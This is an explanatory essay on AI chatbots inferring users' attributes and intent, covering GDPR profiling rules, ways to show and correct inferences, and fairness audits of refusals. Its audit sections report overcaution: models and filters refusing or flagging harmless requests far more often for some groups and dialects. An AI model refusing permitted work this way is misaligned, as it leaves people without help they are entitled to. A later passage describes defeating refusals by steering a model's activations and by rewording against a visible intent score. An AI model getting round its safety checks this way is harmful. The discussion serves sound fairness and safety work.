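
The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted some of these rules broadly. It ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, counts as sensitive data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a company might still be subject to Article 22 if an employee simply approves decisions based on an intent score.

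An intent score that a company stores with a user's account fits the definition of profiling well. Activations that nobody reads are a less clear case. They come from an identifiable person's message and may contain information about that person's health or religion, but they exist only briefly, and the company may never use them to evaluate anyone. The case for calling this profiling is much stronger if the company runs a probe on the activations and acts on the result.

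It is also unclear which decisions affect people significantly enough. Refusing to answer one question about cleaning products probably doesn't, while banning someone from a service they need for work might. Referring someone to the police could have much more serious effects, although OpenAI has staff review such cases.

The right to correction is also hard to apply to a model's inferences about a user. A company can correct a stored note, but a model computes new activations for every message, so there may be no lasting record to correct. It is also hard to show that an estimate is inaccurate. If a probe gives a 30% chance that a user is hostile, the estimate isn't proven wrong when the user is friendly. The European Commission proposed changes to parts of the GDPR in November 2025, including Article 22, so the answers to some of these questions may change.

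### Showing and correcting inferences

A dashboard like the one Chen and colleagues built would help in cases like the GPT-5 experiment, where a stored sport changed the career advice and nobody told the user. The display would need to show uncertainty, because a probe's reading of the model can be wrong. It would also be better to let users choose whether to see sensitive guesses, since other people could see those guesses on a shared screen.

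Asking the user about a suspected purpose may be better than displaying the inference. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, found that participants felt particularly invalidated by refusals when the system wrongly treated their requests as risky or malicious, and that they wanted a chance to explain. One participant felt insulted when she discussed religious practices with ChatGPT and it began offering to talk about fiction instead. Asking what she meant might have avoided the problem.

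A correction should also affect later replies. The results for Gemma suggest that stating the correction in the conversation may not be enough, so a company should correct any stored note about the user and check whether the model's advice changes. If the company has access to the activations, it could also steer the model towards the attribute the user has stated.

### Keeping some attributes out of safety decisions

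A company could decide that race, religion and gender must never affect whether its chatbot refuses a request. Deleting those labels from a user's profile would not achieve this, because dialect, names and topics carry much of the same information. Results from Yan and colleagues suggest that removing a direction from the model's activations isn't reliable either, at least with their method.

Setting a requirement for the decision itself is more practical. Testers would send the same request with different names, dialects or stated identities, and the company would correct the system if the refusals changed. The model could still use the fact that a user is Muslim, for example to recommend a restaurant, but not as evidence of danger.

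Some user attributes justify exceptions to equal treatment. A child may need more protection than an adult, and a nurse may have a good reason to ask about drug doses. A mental health disclosure might justify a gentler answer to a question about self-harm, but it doesn't justify refusing ordinary tasks that an agent could do for anyone else.

### Measuring errors for each group

Checking such a rule requires an error rate for each group and enough honest requests to estimate it. At the rates in the dialect example, 100 honest requests from each group would produce about one false alarm in one group and four in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 requests from each, the counts would be about 20 and 80, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

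The choice of test requests also affects how unequal a model's treatment of groups appears. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of its 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test contained such statements for only some groups. When the wording was the same across groups, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero.

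This suggests that the model was reacting to the words rather than the group. But people who use those words among friends still face more false alarms. An audit should therefore report results for both matched requests, which help find the cause of a difference, and each group's ordinary language, which shows how often its members face false alarms.

Audits should also check for harmful prompts that systems fail to catch. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested text filters for image generators on five English dialects. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed too many harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that 21 open-weight models often refused harmless prompts that mentioned prominent racial and religious groups but failed to block attacks on disabled people.

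Equal error rates aren't enough either, because the rates can be similar across groups and still be bad for nearly everyone. A small filter in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) wrongly flagged 40% to 50% of difficult harmless cases in each of ten languages.

If an audit finds a gap, retraining the detector on harmless requests in the affected dialects is a better first step than setting a separate cut-off for each group. With separate cut-offs, the company would have to infer every user's group before deciding whether to answer, which would worsen the privacy problem and might be unlawful discrimination. For the audit, the company could ask volunteers to state their group, so it wouldn't have to guess anyone's.

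### Would this help people who lie?

A serious objection to letting users see and edit what a model infers is that someone planning a poisoning could watch the intent score while rewording a question, or simply change "hostile" to "friendly".

A control that let users steer a model towards trusting them could help attackers more than lying to the model does. In an experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, Llama 2 answered more harmful requests when the researchers steered it away from seeing the user as selfish, but not when users claimed to be altruistic.

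This is a good reason not to let users edit an intent score or see it live, but a much weaker reason to stop them correcting what the model infers about their gender, education or class. If those attributes don't affect safety decisions, an attacker gains nothing by lying about them. Keeping them out of refusal decisions would also make it safer to let people edit them.

Users should be able to challenge a mistaken view of their purpose by giving the model more information, but not by setting its conclusion. A novelist could explain that a scene needs the victim's symptoms and not the dose. The model could then reconsider the request, treating the explanation as evidence that might be false. This gives a liar a second attempt, but anyone can already rephrase a question after a refusal. An appeal against a ban should go to a person who can see the whole conversation, because a mistaken ban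 harms the user much more than a mistaken refusal.
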